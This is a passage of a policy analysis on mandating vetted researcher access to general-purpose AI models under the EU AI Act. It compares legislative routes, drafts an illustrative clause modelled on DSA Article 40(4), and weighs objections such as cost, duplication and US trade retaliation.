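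**Secondary rules.** The Commission wrote the detailed rules on vetted access because Article 40(13) of the DSA told it to, according to the preamble to its delegated regulation. The AI Act contains no such instruction. For general-purpose models, its delegated powers let the Commission adjust the threshold for systemic risk, the criteria for classifying a model as posing that risk, and the contents of the technical documentation. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts cannot settle the essential elements of a law, and a duty to let outsiders experiment on a company's product would almost certainly count as essential.

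The Commission can use its existing powers to involve more academics, though. It could appoint university researchers as experts under its rules on evaluations, which took just over four months to go from draft to final text. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office a similar option for AI systems that it supervises itself, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. New Article 75a, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets the Office order access to these systems and appoint outside experts and auditors, but allows the information to be used only for the Act's purposes. An appointed academic would be helping with supervision and would have no right to choose the research question or publish the findings.

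**An amendment to the AI Act.** Parliament and the Council could write a right of access for researchers into the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. An amendment can pass quickly, as the Omnibus did when it took effect 250 days after it was proposed. The European Commission presented its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council agreed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

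A researcher-access clause would probably take longer than the Omnibus. The Omnibus had a deadline, because the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026, and most companies wanted the postponement. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024.

The Omnibus left the AI Act's review dates unchanged. Under Article 112, the Commission must:

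- report by 2 August 2028 on amendments that would make supervision more effective, and on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources;
- review the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and propose amendments where appropriate;
- assess how well enforcement works by 2 August 2031.

The 2028 report would be a good time to propose a researcher-access clause, since outside research could make supervision more effective. But the Commission could propose one earlier, because Article 112(10) sets no date for amendments. It requires the Commission to propose them "if necessary", taking into account developments in technology and AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights.

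Secondary rules could delay access more than the vote. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) records that the DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022. Researchers could not apply for vetted access until almost three years later. If the Commission proposed a clause in August 2028, and adoption took as long as it did for the Omnibus and secondary rules as long as they did for the DSA, researchers could not apply until spring 2032. An amendment should therefore set a deadline for secondary rules and let researchers use the DSA's existing procedure and portal until those rules are ready.

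**A separate regulation** on research access could cover platforms, models and high-risk systems together, and let researchers submit one application for a project that needs both conversation records and experiments. It could also address the overlap between the DSA's and the AI Act's meanings of systemic risk. The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force and the AI Act took 39, so a new law would probably need at least two years. It would also reopen settled questions, such as which researchers qualify for platform data. That effort is hard to justify if the aim is only to add general-purpose models.

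An amendment to the AI Act therefore seems the best route for experiments on models. More DSA designations would complement it by giving researchers data on how people use the most popular chatbots. In the meantime, a revised Code could provide experience, particularly on how much computing power researchers need and which publication restrictions are necessary.

### An illustrative clause

The table compares a paraphrase of Article 40(4) with a possible clause for the AI Act. The clause is an illustration that no institution has proposed. Words in bold are new, and the rest comes from Article 40(4). Hannes Snellman reproduces the article's full text.

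| Element | Article 40(4), paraphrased | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | When the Digital Services Coordinator of establishment sends a reasoned request, | When **the AI Office** sends a reasoned request, |
| Who must comply | the provider of a very large online platform or search engine must, | the provider of **a general-purpose AI model that poses systemic risk or forms part of a service designated under the DSA** must, |
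| Deadline | within a reasonable period that the request specifies, | within a reasonable period that the request specifies, |
| What it must provide | give access to data | give access to data **and documents, and allow the operations on the model that the request lists,** |
| To whom | to vetted researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(8), | to vetted researchers who meet the conditions of **this Article**, |
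| Purpose | solely for research that helps detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the Union under Article 34(1) of the DSA, | solely for research that helps detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the Union under Article 34(1) of the DSA **or Article 3(65) of this Regulation**, |
| Countermeasures | and helps assess how adequate, efficient and effective the company's measures under Article 35 are. | and helps assess how adequate, efficient and effective the company's measures **against those risks** are. |

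A second paragraph would define the operations:

> **The request may allow researchers to send automated prompts to a fixed version of the model, read its output probabilities, record or change its activations, and fine-tune it on the provider's servers. It may require a copy of the weights only if no other access can answer the research question.**

A third proposal would also let developers object on the grounds of serious danger to other people, but would keep the rule that a developer who objects must offer an alternative.

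The clause can keep most of the structure of Article 40(4). The largest change is the added phrase on operations. Without it, the clause would rely on a broad reading of "data", which would likely lead to years of litigation over whether the term covers activations.

The clause would cover two kinds of model. A very capable model would be covered because of its systemic risk, even if its developer sold it only to software companies. A less capable model would be covered if it were part of a chatbot that the Commission had designated. A start-up or university with a small model in an unpopular product would not have to give researchers access.

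Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether the clause covers models that a developer uses only internally. Adding the phrase "whether or not the provider has placed it on the market" would show that they intend to include these models. But they would also have to change the definition of a general-purpose AI model and the research exemptions in Article 2, since a court could otherwise conclude that the Act as a whole does not apply. Including these models would make the clause much more useful for research on loss of control, but also much harder to pass.

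Because the clause mainly concerns experiments, it gives the decision to the AI Office. For a project that also needs conversation records, the AI Office could lead and accept the Digital Services Coordinator's assessment of the privacy safeguards.

### Objections to a mandate

**Cost.** A developer would need staff to answer requests and chips to run experiments. Suppose it supports 40 projects a year with $20,000 of computing power each, and employs eight people at a total cost of $250,000 each. It would spend $2.8 million a year. That is 0.028% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 14% for one with sales of $20 million. (All of these figures are assumptions.)

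The illustrative clause would exempt most small developers, because training a model up to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk costs more than $8 million, at $3 an hour for a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. Some companies just above that threshold could still find access expensive to provide, which is another reason to cap the free computing power developers must provide. The Omnibus similarly extends several of the AI Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

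Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the AI Office would also need more resources to assess applications. The DSA offers a way to fund this, since it charges designated services an annual supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. AI developers would need a different formula, such as a share of revenue, because those that make a loss would pay nothing under the DSA's.

The EU has just amended the AI Act to make compliance easier, so a proposal for a new duty may seem badly timed. Parliament passed the amendments, known as the Omnibus, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies could reasonably complain that the EU was adding a burden soon after promising to remove some.

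The reasons behind the Omnibus do not count strongly against researcher access, though. The European Parliament and Council explain in its preamble that compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A duty to give researchers access to general-purpose models does not depend on those standards or authorities. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, which shows that lawmakers were still willing to add rules when they saw an urgent need. Researcher access may find less support, because its absence does not produce victims whom politicians can point to.

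One objection to a researcher-access clause is duplication. A large developer may already have to deal with the AI Office's evaluators, the Code's outside evaluators, the auditors the DSA requires and researchers using Article 40, and another group would ask for some of the same material. The usual reply is that regulators and researchers need different things from that material, and Hartmann and colleagues give two examples of outsiders finding what official checks had missed.

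Several auditors examined the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, without exposing its fraud. Investigative journalists eventually exposed it. This supports the case for outside scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence for a legal right to data, because the journalists relied heavily on whistleblowers. The Gender Shades study is closer to AI research. It tested commercial facial-analysis products through their APIs and found that they worked worst for darker-skinned women. The US standards institute's regular tests of facial recognition had not measured such differences between groups. Several companies improved their products after the study.

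A clause could avoid some of the duplication. If a developer has already run an experiment for the AI Office, the developer could offer the researcher those results, provided they answer her question and she can check how they were obtained. Evaluators under the Code and vetted researchers could use the same servers and safeguards. Since the AI Office would approve the requests, it would know when two teams were asking for nearly the same thing. It should not automatically reject the second request, because repeating an experiment is often the only way to find a mistake.

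Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers may lack technical knowledge, or may try many measures and report only those that show harm. They reply that other researchers could quickly check such a result and that civil society groups have no interest in damaging their own reputation. The first point holds only if those other researchers get the same access. The second is too optimistic, since an alarming finding can bring an advocacy group attention and donations. Article 40 provides a useful safeguard by having the coordinator publish an overview of each approved project, which anyone can compare with the published results.

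Most of the developers that the clause would affect are American. Pierri and colleagues describe how opponents of the DSA, in campaigns that reached tens of millions of people, have called it censorship and threatened tariffs as leverage in trade talks. They also report that some platforms hinted at legal action against researchers and NGOs. A law that forced American companies to open their most valuable products to European-approved researchers could provoke stronger US opposition.

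Censorship is a weak objection to researcher access, because reading a model's output probabilities does not remove anyone's writing. The clause would apply to European and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU, as well as American ones. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would partly address the concern that European rules could expose American technology.

These replies might not prevent retaliation. Tariffs would hit carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments vote in the Council. American pressure did not stop the Commission from fining X in December 2025 or designating ChatGPT in August 2026, but the Commission took both decisions under existing law. An amendment would need the support of a majority of member states representing most of the EU's population, and some of them might lose more from a trade dispute than they would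 gain from research on AI.
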